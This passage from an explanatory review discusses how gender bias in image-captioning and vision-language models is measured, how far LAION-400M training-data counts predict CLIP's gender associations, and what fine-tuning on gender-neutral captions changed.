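Captions need their own bias measure because they can show bias in words other than those for the object and the gender. Nair and colleagues selected captions in which women and men appeared equally often with each object but with different verbs, so that men were more often "lying" on a bed and women "sitting" on one. The older measures, which use only objects and gender, detected no bias. The bias value used in DBAC rose from 0.64 to 0.89 as the researchers increased the difference between the verbs used for women and men.

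They then tested 13 captioning models on COCO. All 13 gender-to-object scores were negative, from −0.09 to −0.76. Eight of the object-to-gender scores were positive, the highest at 0.27. Nair and colleagues conclude that the models reduced bias in naming objects but often increased it in naming gender.

The second conclusion has good support. As the researchers covered more of the people in the pictures, the object-to-gender score of one model, BLIP, rose from 0.10 to 0.33, as expected if the model has to rely on the surroundings.

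The first conclusion is shakier because of how the formula weights object words. Suppose half the pictures show women. People mention handbags in 5% of captions, and the attacker is right 70% of the time, so H is 0.7 × 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.07. A model mentions handbags in 3% of captions, but its captions reveal gender better, so the attacker is right 80% of the time. M is then 0.048, and DBAC is −0.19. The model gets a lower bias score mainly because it mentions fewer handbags.

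### How much the training data explains

CLIP's training data is too large for people to label by hand. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million pictures with text, and researchers have used it to train versions of CLIP. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used other models to label this collection.

The researchers used a detector to find people and removed very small figures, which left about 200 million people. Three chat models then labeled a sample of 3 million as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 examples on which the models agreed, but relaxed this rule for some of the rarer mixed cases. They used most of these examples to train a classifier that labeled the remaining people.

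The classifier was right on 97.2% of the held-out test examples, but those were mostly easy cases, because the chat models had agreed on them. On FACET, where annotators had labeled the people, it was right 90% of the time. Two people also checked 648 pictures and found no women labeled as men or men labeled as women. They found that the classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden, so the data may look somewhat more stereotyped than it is.

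About 42% of the people were labeled as men and 35% as women. Men appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than expected from their share of the pictures. That fits the 2021 test in which CLIP gave crime-related labels to more male faces than female faces, although OpenAI trained CLIP on a different collection.

For each of more than 2,000 words, mostly social roles such as "sailor", Girrbach and colleagues then calculated the share of women in the training pictures whose text contained the word. They also measured how much closer a version of CLIP trained on this data placed the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. In a straight-line fit, the share of women explained 57% to 71% of the variation in this difference, depending on the test pictures. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data, it explained about 64%.

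So simple counts in the training data are a good guide to which words a model will associate with women. Nobody retrained the models on changed data, though, so we can't conclude that the counts caused 60% to 70% of the bias. The measure also covers only associations with words, so it can't be used to predict how often a model reports a handbag that isn't there.

### Training on gender-neutral text

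If captions teach a model to associate gender with objects, removing gender from the captions might weaken that association. In 2023, Cabello and colleagues replaced words such as "woman" and "sister" with "person" and "sibling" in captions, and trained existing models on them for one more pass through the data. They raised the share of neutral captions from 15% to 100% during the pass to avoid an abrupt change. They also gave the original models an extra pass with ordinary captions, to separate the effect of the neutral words from that of longer training.

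The models used neutral words more often. When one version of LXMERT filled in a hidden word for a person, its share of neutral answers rose from about 20% to 37%. The scores for getting gender right became almost perfect, but part of that improvement was automatic because the researchers always counted a neutral word as correct.

After further training for practical tasks, most models had smaller differences in accuracy between pictures of women, men and people of unstated gender when they answered questions from one dataset or matched pictures with text. The account of LXMERT is inconsistent, describing the gap on that dataset as both slightly larger and 4.5 points smaller. Bias amplification did not change consistently. On a second set of questions, it fell for ALBEF and rose for BLIP.

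When Cabello and colleagues used neutral captions to search for pictures, all the models returned about twice as many pictures of men as of women. Much of that imbalance was already in the validation pictures, which included 345 of men and 207 of women, or 1.7 to 1.

Neutral captions also leave the pictures unchanged, so a model can still learn to associate handbags with women's appearance.
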